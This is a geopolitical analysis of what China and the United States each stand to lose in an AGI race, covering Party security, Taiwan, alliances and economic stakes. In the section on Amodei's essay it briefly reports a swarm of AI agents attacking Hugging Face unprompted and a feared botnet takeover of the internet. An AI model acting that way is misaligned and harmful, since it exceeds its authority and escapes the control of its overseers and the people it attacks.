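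For China, the worst outcome would be to become dependent on American AGI and then lose access to it. If Chinese banks, hospitals and factories had reorganised their work around an American system, a cut-off during a political crisis could disrupt all of them within days. Beijing could prevent this by keeping American AI out of important industries, though it would give up some growth. If China built its own AGI only six to nine months after the United States, American companies would have little time to take over markets.

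### Jobs lost to China's own AI

AI could also harm Chinese workers if China won the race. A record 12.7 million students were due to enter the labour market in 2026, just as AI threatened to replace more entry-level jobs, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads*. Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, attributed the growing pressure on employment partly to weak demand and partly to companies' use of AI. The government is trying to adapt the labour market to the technology, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

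Most of these job losses would happen whichever country built AGI first, so they are not part of China's stake in the race. A Chinese AGI might replace Chinese office workers sooner than an American one that Beijing kept out. The stake includes only the extra losses that an American AGI would cause, such as jobs that Chinese companies rush to automate because American competitors have cut their prices. A leader worried mainly about unemployed graduates would have reason to slow the use of AI at home or spend more on welfare and retraining, but sabotaging an American laboratory would do little to help those graduates.

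### Would losing the growth race end Party rule?

Those who think it would can point to hidden opposition. The economist Timur Kuran argued that communist rule in the Soviet bloc collapsed suddenly because people had concealed their views until they saw others protest. If about a third of Chinese people do not really support the Party, and many now blame the system for their poverty, a sharp fall in incomes could bring large numbers into the streets at once. Losing to the United States would also embarrass the Party, which has long presented science and technology as the way to national strength. A shrinking economy would leave less money for the pensions, public services and police that help keep order.

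The Party has, however, survived a long slowdown, a property slump and record youth unemployment. If China lost the AGI race, it would probably grow more slowly than the United States while Chinese incomes kept rising. People who compare their lives with their own past might hardly notice the difference. The Party could also blame Washington for any hardship, and many people would believe it if Washington had in fact cut off access to AGI. China's leaders also don't behave as if slow growth would soon bring them down. An article from the Japan Economic Foundation argues that Xi needs growth to keep his legitimacy, yet has resisted the market reforms that would help restore growth. Those reforms would be far less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power.

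The evidence for this second view is stronger. Losing the growth race would hurt China's people and the Party, but both could recover if China later built or copied AGI. It would threaten the Party's survival only in combination with other shocks, most plausibly a sudden fall in living standards together with either a split among the leaders or security forces refusing to act against protesters. Foreign subversion or a humiliation over Taiwan might help cause such a split. Xi himself could lose office more easily, because his colleagues could blame him for the failure and keep the Party in power.

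Fear of slower growth is therefore a weak motive for war. Mazzocco and Kennedy cite Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, who doubts that public discontent over the economy would decisively affect China's military decisions. An attack on American data centres would also probably end China's trade with the United States, and perhaps with American allies, immediately causing the export losses that the attack was meant to prevent.

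## Chinese leaders: Party control, Taiwan and national rejuvenation

Slower growth alone would probably not bring down the Chinese Communist Party, and its leaders do not put the economy first when they list the dangers they face. When Xi Jinping named seven major risks to the "China Dream" in 2019, he began with politics and ideology, according to *China's National Security* (Heath, 2025). An American AGI could therefore alarm Beijing even if it did not slow China's growth. The United States might use it to weaken the Party's control of the country, or to prevent China from ever taking Taiwan.

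### Political security

Xi announced a "holistic" concept of national security in 2014. It originally covered eleven fields, including the economy, culture and the environment, and officials have added more since. Political security, the safety of the Party's own rule, ranks above the others. In a 2025 white paper the government described it as the foundation of national security. The definition of security in the National Security Law of 2015, which Heath quotes, also lists threats to "the state's power to govern" first, before sovereignty, territory, public welfare and the economy.

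Xi also shifted the lead role in handling foreign threats from the military to a civilian-led National Security Commission, founded in 2013, which the military supports. Heath, a RAND researcher who used to analyse China for the US government, infers that China's leaders see little danger of invasion and worry much more about subversion, unrest and economic disruption.

Under this doctrine, a foreign technology can threaten national security without damaging anything. If a foreign chatbot gave students in Shanghai an accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, a security official would see the chatbot as a threat to the Party's rule, because the students would have learned something the Party keeps out of their schoolbooks.

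### The lesson of the Soviet collapse

Chinese leaders look to the Soviet Union to understand how they could lose power. In January 2013, two months after taking over the Party, Xi told senior officials that a fierce struggle over ideology was an important reason the Soviet party had fallen. He said critics had discredited Lenin, Stalin and the party's whole history, party bodies had stopped working, and the party had lost control of the army. The party, which had nearly 20 million members, then fell apart with little resistance.

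The Soviet Union still had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons at the time, which deterred invasion but did not keep the party in power. Fearon argues that AGI would not let anyone safely invade a nuclear power, but that is little comfort to leaders who mainly fear being overthrown from within.

Three months after Xi's speech, the Party circulated an internal memo that became known as Document No. 9. It opened by describing the Party's affairs as in good order, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Communiqué on the Current State of the Ideological Sphere (Document No. 9)* (2013). It then warned officials against seven "false ideological trends, positions, and activities". China Digital Times' *ChinaFile Translation of the CCP's "Document 9"* lists Western constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society and the Western idea of journalism among them. Another was "historical nihilism",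 the Party's term for attacks on its version of history, which Xi had blamed for the Soviet collapse. A crackdown on rights lawyers, activists and journalists followed. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) expresses confidence that the leaked text was authentic, but could not establish whether it reflected the views of the whole leadership or one faction.

Senior officials continue to repeat this message. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), an April article for the Party journal Qiushi, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that "anti-China forces" had never stopped trying to westernise and split the country, and that their targets were Party leadership and the socialist system. As head of China's main civilian intelligence service, Chen advises on such threats and acts against them.

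Xi's reading of the Soviet collapse is selective. The Soviet economy had also stagnated, its computer industry was years behind America's, and its armed forces consumed a large share of national output. Someone who stressed those failures would worry most about falling behind in technology, while someone who shared Xi's emphasis would worry most about foreign ideas reaching Party members and soldiers. A rival's AGI could raise both fears, which may be why Chinese officials want both more AI and tighter control over it.

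### What Chinese officials fear from a rival's AI

Chen gave the most detailed official account of these fears in September 2026, in the magazine of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). The first of the six risks he listed was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

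Chen fears that a rival could get inside China's networks and communications. He wrote that some countries and organisations could already find large numbers of software flaws and combine them into complex attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade", though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He complained that careless Chinese users were entering sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chinese leaders have had good reason to expect such spying since 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency,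 disclosed American hacking of Chinese networks.

He also fears that a rival could turn the public against the Party. He warned that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to invent political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) described "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare" as Beijing's top concerns. The list experiments suggest that many Chinese people hide their opinions of the government, so officials cannot know how many would respond to such a campaign.

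There is less direct evidence that leaders fear AI-driven influence over the elite. Chen mentioned AI systems that build profiles of people, which could help a foreign agency decide whom to recruit or blackmail. Xi does worry about the loyalty of senior officials. In January 2026 he removed Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. The official explanation cited both corruption and damage to the Party's absolute control of the army. If Xi distrusts his generals, he has reason to fear a rival that could read their messages and identify those who are discontented.

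Chinese officials also fear an opponent that could dictate terms. Echoing Xi's speech of July 2026, Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. A year earlier, he had accused certain countries of exploiting their "first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony" (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). His remarks suggest that he expects whichever country leads in a technology to write rules that keep others behind.

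Some Chinese scholars have similar expectations. Deal (2021), in *Competing with a Totalitarian PRC*, quotes the political scientist Yan Xuetong, who argued in 2020 that whichever of China and the United States achieved absolute dominance of the digital economy would lead the world. He thought China would probably overtake the United States. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, writes that China sees American policy as an attempt to contain its AI and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. But Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, urges both countries not to treat the competition as an existential struggle.

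Chen's article is good evidence of the leadership's official priorities, but weaker evidence of how strongly anyone believes in these dangers, because his ministry can expect more money and power when leaders feel threatened. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, points out that Chen followed all the conventions of official language, but still concludes that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its political control.

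Most of these dangers already exist, whoever builds AGI first. Anyone can use today's models, including Chinese ones, to spread rumours. An American AGI would add to the danger mainly while China had none of its own. During that time, American agencies might find flaws in Chinese networks faster than Chinese defenders could fix them. If Chinese laboratories built AGI within a year, the defenders would have a comparable tool but could not recover any secrets already lost.

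### National rejuvenation: a promise with a date

The Party has promised to achieve national rejuvenation by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. Its intermediate goal is to "basically" achieve socialist modernisation by 2035. Few governments give the public such a clear date to judge them by.

Taiwan, the first of Xi's red lines, is part of the promised rejuvenation. *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025) notes that the government called reunification "indispensable to national rejuvenation" in a 2022 white paper. If Taiwan were still separate in 2049, the Party would have failed by its own definition. But no leader has announced a deadline for reunification itself, and the white paper described development as the key to achieving it peacefully.

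Xi was born in 1953 and would turn 96 in 2049, so he is unlikely to answer for the final result. But his colleagues can judge much earlier whether China is on course.

### How a lasting American lead could break the promise

If China built AGI six to nine months after the United States, it would still have more than 20 years to recover before the deadline. The promise would be in danger only if the American lead kept growing, or if the United States used a short lead to make a change that China could not undo.

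If American AGI made it much easier to find and sink ships in the Taiwan Strait, a Chinese invasion would be more likely to fail. Beijing's threat to use force would then do less to deter Taiwan's leaders from declaring formal independence. If they declared it under American protection, Xi would have to choose between publicly accepting the loss and starting a war he expected to lose. China might catch up in AI a year later, but by then other countries might have recognised Taiwan.

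This would require Taiwan's leaders to take an enormous gamble and Washington to support a step it has long discouraged. Chinese officials may think it more likely than outsiders do. In his April article, Chen accused outside forces of arming Taiwan, and accused the island's governing party of relying on them to seek independence.

A lasting American lead could also hurt the chances of peaceful reunification with Taiwan. Beijing hopes that a richer and stronger China will eventually persuade or pressure the Taiwanese to accept its rule. They would have less reason to accept Chinese rule if the United States were visibly pulling ahead.

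China's history would make a technological defeat more painful. Chinese schoolchildren learn about a "century of humiliation" that began with the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, when British steamships and guns overwhelmed a technologically backward empire. China gave up Hong Kong after that war, and Taiwan after losing to Japan in 1895. The Party sums up the lesson in a slogan, "the backward get beaten", and takes credit for ending the humiliation in 1949. If the United States built AGI and then dictated terms to Beijing, many Chinese people might blame the Party for letting China be humiliated again. Xi has told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to "face the gaps squarely" in AI, according to Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security*.

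The slogan leaves out part of the history. Heath points out that China's fleet had better warships than Japan's in 1894 and lost to a more skilful and determined enemy. The defeat was humiliating, but the Qing dynasty ruled for another 17 years.

### Dangers from China's own AI

The threat to the Party's control would remain even if China won the race. The students in Shanghai could learn about 1989 from a Chinese AGI just as well as from an American one, unless its makers found a reliable way to prevent it. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China had used AI products, according to Chen. Companies must already register public AI services and put them through a government security review before launch.

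Chinese regulators also worry that people could lose control of AI. The day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework concentrates on robots and on AI agents, which act with little supervision, and companies have no legal duty to follow it. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a People's Daily commentator that safety should be the top priority in developing superintelligence. The newspaper said in an editor's note that it did not necessarily share the views in the interview, so the interview is better evidence of permitted debate than of policy.

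AGI could also strengthen the Party by helping it censor, monitor and predict dissent. If leaders expect this benefit, coming second would delay it. But if they mainly fear an AI that nobody can control, they would gain more from slowing both countries' programmes than from overtaking the United States.

### Changing the definition of success

The Party has changed the basis of its claim to rule before. Heath, Wang and Zheng (2025), in *Political Legitimacy and the People's Liberation Army*, identify three successive bases since 1949. Until 1979 the Party relied on the prestige of the revolution and its leaders. From 1979 to 2002 it offered prosperity, and since then it has relied on "national populism", which includes defending the nation's interests more assertively. Heath and colleagues think another change is probably under way or about to begin. If the Party lost the AGI race, it could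 point to other signs of national strength, such as China's factories or the wide use of AI in its economy.

Officials have been flexible about Taiwan too. In 2022 the Foreign Ministry said that China had "effectively safeguarded" its core interests there over the past ten years, although the island was no closer to Beijing's rule. Heath argues that Western scholars seriously overstate Taiwan's importance to the Party's legitimacy. The Party has ruled for more than 70 years without Taiwan. When its leaders list the main threats to their rule, they usually name corruption, unemployment, crime and subversion, and almost never mention the island.

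But although the Party has promised for 70 years to recover Taiwan, it has never had to survive Taiwan becoming independent. The Party also has to control what people hear if it wants to redefine success. If American AI could get past Chinese censorship, the Party would find it harder to explain away a failure.

### War as a danger to the regime

The People's Liberation Army began as the Party's armed wing and formally remains so. Heath argues that its main purpose is to keep the Party in power, and that fighting foreign enemies comes second. Each unit's commander shares authority with a political officer. Commanders have asked Party committees even whether a malfunctioning submarine should surface. Enlisted soldiers spend up to 40 percent of their training time on politics. These arrangements help the Party control the army but make it less effective in battle, and China's leaders have accepted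 that tradeoff for decades.

Heath concludes that Chinese leaders regard a major war as unnecessary and potentially catastrophic. They have not tried to build public support for one, which governments planning a war usually do. Heath and colleagues add that national populism under Xi has made the Party more sensitive to military casualties, though it has also encouraged the Party to act more assertively.

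Heath's evidence is open to challenge. He relies partly on the absence of published Chinese studies on how to defeat American forces or occupy Taiwan, but he accepts that a secret plan for fighting the United States probably exists. He also calls the evidence from weapons purchases ambiguous. China's official defence budget rose from about $22 billion in 2003 to $231 billion in 2024, a large sum if the army's purpose is mainly political, as he argues.

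A lost war can destroy a regime much faster than a lost technology race. Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982, and its forces there surrendered in June. The president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, fell from power within days, and Argentines elected a civilian government the next year. A government that falls behind in technology usually has years to copy its rival or blame someone else.

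Military defeat doesn't always bring down a government, however. The Chinese army suffered heavy losses in Vietnam in 1979, but the Party stayed in power. That war lasted about a month, and Chinese censors controlled the news about it. A failed invasion of Taiwan would be much harder to hide.

Deal sees more danger of war than Heath does. In testimony to a US congressional commission, she pointed to China's conflicts in Korea in 1950, with India in 1962, on the Soviet border in 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. Each came when Party leaders faced trouble at home and feared that foreign rivals would exploit it. In 1962, for example, China was still suffering from the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous attempt to industrialise the country. An American AGI breakthrough during a crisis in China could produce the same fear. Deal also notes that Chinese officials are slow to pass on bad news,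 so Xi might misjudge both the American threat and his own army.

All of Deal's examples ended in fighting, so they cannot show how often a domestic setback leads to war. The 1989 crisis, the Party's worst since Mao's death, did not lead to war. The four conflicts also took place on or near China's borders, where its leaders could hope to keep them limited. They could not expect to keep a conflict limited after bombing data centres in Virginia.

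### Which losses would be existential

| Loss | For the Party | For China as a state |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the 2049 goals | Costly, but the Party could redefine success | Costly |
| Following American rules on technology | Costly | Costly |
| Taiwan's formal independence | Possibly existential, and a greater danger to Xi personally | Costly |
| Subversion that splits the leadership or the army | Existential | Probably survivable |
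| Losing a non-nuclear war over Taiwan | Possibly existential | Costly |
| Losing a reliable nuclear deterrent | Possibly existential | Possibly existential |
| Nuclear war with the United States | Existential | Existential |

Successful subversion most clearly passes the test for the Party, because the Party would be unlikely to regain its monopoly on power after losing it. Chinese leaders evidently believe that foreign powers want to end that monopoly, but there is much weaker evidence that they expect a rival's AGI to succeed where decades of other efforts have failed. Taiwan's independence is harder to classify, because Xi's colleagues might save the Party by removing him and blaming him for the loss.

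The Party presents its own survival and China's as inseparable. The Soviet Union broke up into 15 countries soon after its party lost power, but Russians made up only about half of its population. More than 90 percent of China's people are Han Chinese, so China would have a better chance of holding together if the Party lost power. Its people might still suffer terribly. China survived as a state after the Qing dynasty fell in 1912, but it went through decades of warlord rule, invasion and civil war.

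The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, so it could survive as a state without the island. An American AGI would endanger the state mainly by making China's nuclear forces vulnerable. Chen wrote in April that the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel had shown the value of AI in identifying targets. Locating every Chinese missile submarine and mobile launcher would be far harder. If Xi believed that the United States was close to doing so, he would have a reason to act for the survival of the country as well as the Party. But an attack could start the nuclear war he feared.

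## American leaders: primacy, alliances and the technological lead

Chinese leaders fear that an American AGI could help to end their party's rule. American leaders have no monopoly on power to protect, but they say that the United States would lose its primacy if China took the lead. The country could also lose its alliances and the technological lead that has driven up American share prices.

### What the government says it would lose

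The Trump administration set out its aims for AI in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. Three senior officials wrote in the introduction that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. They argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. President Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

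These are losses of position, and the officials' comparison of the contest to the space race suggests that a country can survive them. The Soviet Union lasted another 22 years after losing the race to the Moon in 1969.

Parts of the plan resemble what Chinese officials say about American AI. It directs the Department of Commerce to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, much as Chinese regulators screen chatbots for forbidden ideas. It also directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. A government would need such information to judge whether a rival was close to AGI.

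The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (December 2025) puts the country's survival as an independent, sovereign republic first among its aims. AI appears later, in a list of five "core, vital national interests" abroad. Four concern regions of the world, and the fifth is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The commission that ranked American interests in 2000 reserved "vital" for interests whose loss would endanger the country's survival, which few people would say of technical standards.

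The administration rejects permanent domination of the world as a goal and criticises earlier American leaders for seeking it. But it insists that the United States must prevent anyone else from dominating the world, and in some cases even a single region. A Chinese AGI would threaten this aim most directly. The White House gives the example of the South China Sea, which carries a third of the world's shipping each year. A hostile power that controlled it could charge tolls, or close and reopen it at will.

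The same strategy that rejects "domination" still calls for the United States to remain the world's strongest and richest country "for decades to come". It describes economic and technological preeminence as the surest way to prevent a large war. A Chinese official who also read the AI plan, which seeks "dominance", might see little difference between the two terms.

Official language about China has changed more than the interest in technology. Scott Anderson, a scholar at Brookings, notes that the 2025 strategy dropped the explicit focus on major-power competition shared by the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. In August 2026 the administration published a companion strategy on science and technology, which names China as a threat. According to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026), the companion strategy seeks an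 American battlefield advantage in three priority areas: undersea technology, space, and AI and autonomy.

### Congress and the call for a Manhattan Project

Congress's advisers on China had gone further than either administration. In November 2024, the top recommendation of the 32 that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as AI that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

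The commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable project. The original Manhattan Project also began with American leaders' fear that a rival, Germany, would build an atomic bomb first. They learned late in the war that the German programme was far behind. The commission can only advise, and eight months later the Trump administration chose to rely on private companies and to help them mainly by cutting regulation and supporting new data centres.

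At an event in June 2026, Senator Jim Banks called the AI race a moral one that the country could not afford to lose to its "biggest adversary", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI at the same event to the spider that turned Peter Parker into Spider-Man. He said it could create a superhero or a supervillain, and cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Two days earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. In May, while American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing, Bessent had called keeping the lead "of utmost importance", Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

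None of these politicians explained what would happen to the United States if it lost. Banks and Mast were speaking at a discussion of export controls, where a frightening account of China helps the case for tighter rules. Companies have a similar incentive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China while pressing for a larger military AI budget. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that either America or its adversaries would own AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

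Such people may believe what they say even when it serves their interests. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds that American policymakers and think tanks are especially likely to believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins. If a president shares this belief, it will affect decisions about war whether or not it is true.

### Amodei's case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger

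Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the best-known versions of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay that mainly called for AI development to slow down. He gives two reasons for slowing. The first is that AI progress has become much faster since about the summer because AI can help build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

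He proposes that companies first admit outside evaluators, that AI companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that governments finally seek a deal with authoritarian states. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If American companies are seven months ahead and slow down by eight, a Chinese project takes the lead.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage on China from an essay by Amodei, who writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to take risks with misaligned AI that American companies are carefully preventing. If the Chinese avoided accidents, he adds, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His confidence in American care is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, which describes a serious failure at OpenAI and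 admits to milder ones at Anthropic.

Some people thought even this limited slowdown was too dangerous. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump, who was posting that week about winning the AI race.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had explained more fully in May how a Chinese lead could harm the United States. It begins with the armed forces. When a new model can pick targets or coordinate swarms of drones, the company argues, the government that controls it could deploy it within weeks. The company also points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in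 AI would extend to other fields.

In Anthropic's view, the United States could lose a great deal even if it stays ahead of China, should its lead remain small. In the bad scenario in its paper, Chinese models in 2028 are still a few months behind, but China uses them more widely in its factories and army and sells them more cheaply abroad. In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. The company also says that the word "race" misleads people into expecting a finish line, and it describes an ongoing contest instead. This suggests that a Chinese lead would be serious but reversible.

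### The missing steps between a better model and domination

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues. But he calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain", a debater's term for a case that leaves out the steps between cause and effect. A country can have the best model and still be behind in robotics, cyber defence or the use of AI in hospitals. A drone attack needs minerals, factories, engineers, trained units and transport to the battlefield. Bauschard asks what the leading country could do that the other side could not counter, and for how long.

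He also finds a contradiction in the essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control yet assumes that Chinese AI would obey Beijing well enough to conquer democracies.

Factories also give Americans a reason to worry, because China makes most of the world's small drones. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, argues in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (The Cipher Brief) that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to command systems and operational data. On that view, China could gain a military advantage with the second-best model.

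The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that China would be faster. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he draws on his research into more than ten technologies that spread through whole economies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it mattered more in communications, transport and logistics than in the weapons that drew attention. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. Ding also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military.

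Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's sloppy work. An army would have to make far larger adjustments. Ding admits that AI could spread faster than electricity did if it improves itself.

Ding's strongest evidence comes from technologies that could not help install themselves. He joked in May that AGI is always two years away, but the acceleration Amodei described four months later makes that remark less convincing. The evidence about armies remains more convincing. Even if an AI writes its own software, an army still has to wait for new drones, trained crews and commanders who trust the AI. Cyberattacks need much less equipment, so the "weeks, not years" claim is more believable for them.

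The American advantage in computing power also makes a lasting Chinese lead less likely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that advantage at about nine to one. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China to run AI workers in the economy or defend networks.

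Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Because laboratories cannot split research perfectly among more machines, this might make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. If a Chinese laboratory got six months ahead, the American one would then gain 0.9 months on it every month and catch up in a little under seven months. But the leading laboratory would have better AI for research, so catching up could take longer. If that better AI nearly doubled the speed of Chinese research, the Americans might never catch up.

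Parrack warns that the United States could also lose its lead overnight if China stole its models. The two countries would then be level, and American leaders would have less at stake than if China were ahead.

### Extended deterrence: protecting allies by threat

The United States could remain safe at home and still lose its allies. Washington has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary, in the hope of deterring attacks on them. Strategists call this extended deterrence, and it is harder to make believable than a threat to defend one's own country. If an enemy struck Seoul, an American president who retaliated might lose Los Angeles. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, whose country had tested its own bomb the year before, asked President Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris.

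The American promise to defend allies is easier to believe while American forces can win without nuclear weapons. If Chinese AI could reliably find and sink American ships in the western Pacific, a war over South Korea or Japan would force Washington to choose between abandoning its ally and threatening to use nuclear weapons first. If China could also cut power to American cities, helping the ally would do more harm to the United States. Officials in Seoul and Tokyo could start making other arrangements because they doubted American help, even without proof that the Americans would stay out.

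An ally might spend more on its own forces, move closer to Beijing, or both. In 2016 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, announced a "separation" from the United States and sought Chinese investment. His successor reversed course and in 2023 gave American troops access to four more bases. A country could similarly move toward Beijing after a Chinese AGI breakthrough, and return to Washington if the Americans caught up.

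Nuclear weapons would be harder to reverse. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll published in 2022, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. When asked to choose, 67 percent preferred a South Korean arsenal and 9 percent preferred American weapons deployed in South Korea. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, put support for a national arsenal at about 76 percent. Experts are more cautious. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders in 2024, 53 percent opposed a national arsenal and 34 percent supported it.

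Japanese opinion is very different. In a 2020 study by Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, about 75 percent of Japanese people wanted Japan to join the international treaty banning nuclear weapons, although their government relies on American ones. Polls usually find that only a small minority want a Japanese bomb.

These surveys did not cover AI, and South Koreans face a threat from North Korea's weapons as well as from China, so the polls cannot predict what either public would want after a Chinese breakthrough. They do suggest that South Korea would be more likely than Japan to respond by building nuclear weapons. That would hurt the United States, because a decision in Seoul could start a war that draws in American troops.

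### What the alliances are worth to Washington

By the administration's count, America's allies and partners have economies worth $35 trillion and, together with the $30 trillion economy of the United States, make up more than half of the world economy. Allied companies also supply much of the hardware that American AI depends on. TSMC of Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, Samsung of South Korea makes memory, and ASML of the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines that no Chinese company can yet match. If these companies' home governments moved closer to China, the United States could lose the advantage in computing power that would help it recover if China built AGI first.

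*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged Washington to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, helped write it and, a few months later, the paper that proposed MAIM.

The current administration appears to value alliances less than its predecessors did. The White House says the days of the United States propping up the world order "like Atlas are over". It wants allies to take the main responsibility for their own regions, and NATO members to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence. But it also lists the alliance network among America's great advantages and wants Asian allies to help prevent China from seizing Taiwan. A president with this outlook might accept the loss of an ally that Biden would have tried hard to keep. Because the strategy is public, some allies may start hedging against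 a loss of American support before any Chinese AGI exists.

### Chinese models in allied markets

China can also compete for America's allies by giving its models away. The AI Action Plan says that open models "have geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The administration wants allies to build on American technology rather than China's.

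Governments and companies with sensitive data like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines. The models also appeal to anyone who dislikes depending on an American supplier. Ding notes that even Perplexity, an American AI search company, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship.

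That example suggests open weights give Beijing limited influence. Once a company in Seoul has downloaded a model, the Chinese developer cannot switch it off or read what people type into it, unless the model contains a hidden flaw. Beijing has far more control when a Chinese data centre hosts the model. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and the Communist Party gains influence over those markets.

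For now, American companies have the advantage with large customers. Anthropic reports that businesses adopt Chinese open models less than the best closed ones, and that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their own best models private. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in this account. If China built AGI and released it as an open-weight model, American companies would lose sales, but the United States could download it too. A Chinese AGI that stayed secret would be more dangerous to American interests.

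### Growth, share prices and the next election

The AI boom supports the American economy because companies spend heavily on building data centres, and because rising share prices make shareholders feel richer, so they spend more too. If the two effects together had raised GDP by 1 percent, that would be $300 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

Spending on data centres adds less to GDP than its size suggests, because many of the chips are imported. When an American company buys a Taiwanese chip for $30,000, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP does not change. The chip contributes to American output only when someone uses it to produce something.

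If a Chinese AGI ended the boom in this example, the United States would lose the $300 billion, which is less than a normal year's growth. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, GDP fell by about 4 percent. A crash could still do more harm than the boom did good, especially if companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres and could not repay.

Shareholders would lose money sooner. Investors have paid high prices for shares in American technology companies because they expect large profits from AI, and a Chinese competitor could take those profits. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Its shares recovered within months as investors decided that demand for chips would keep growing. They might not recover so quickly if China built an AGI that American laboratories could not match.

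Today's figures also leave out growth that American leaders expect. The White House hopes for a $40 trillion economy in the 2030s. If AGI produces much of that growth and Chinese companies capture it instead of American ones, the United States could lose trillions of dollars a year, though nobody can measure this loss yet.

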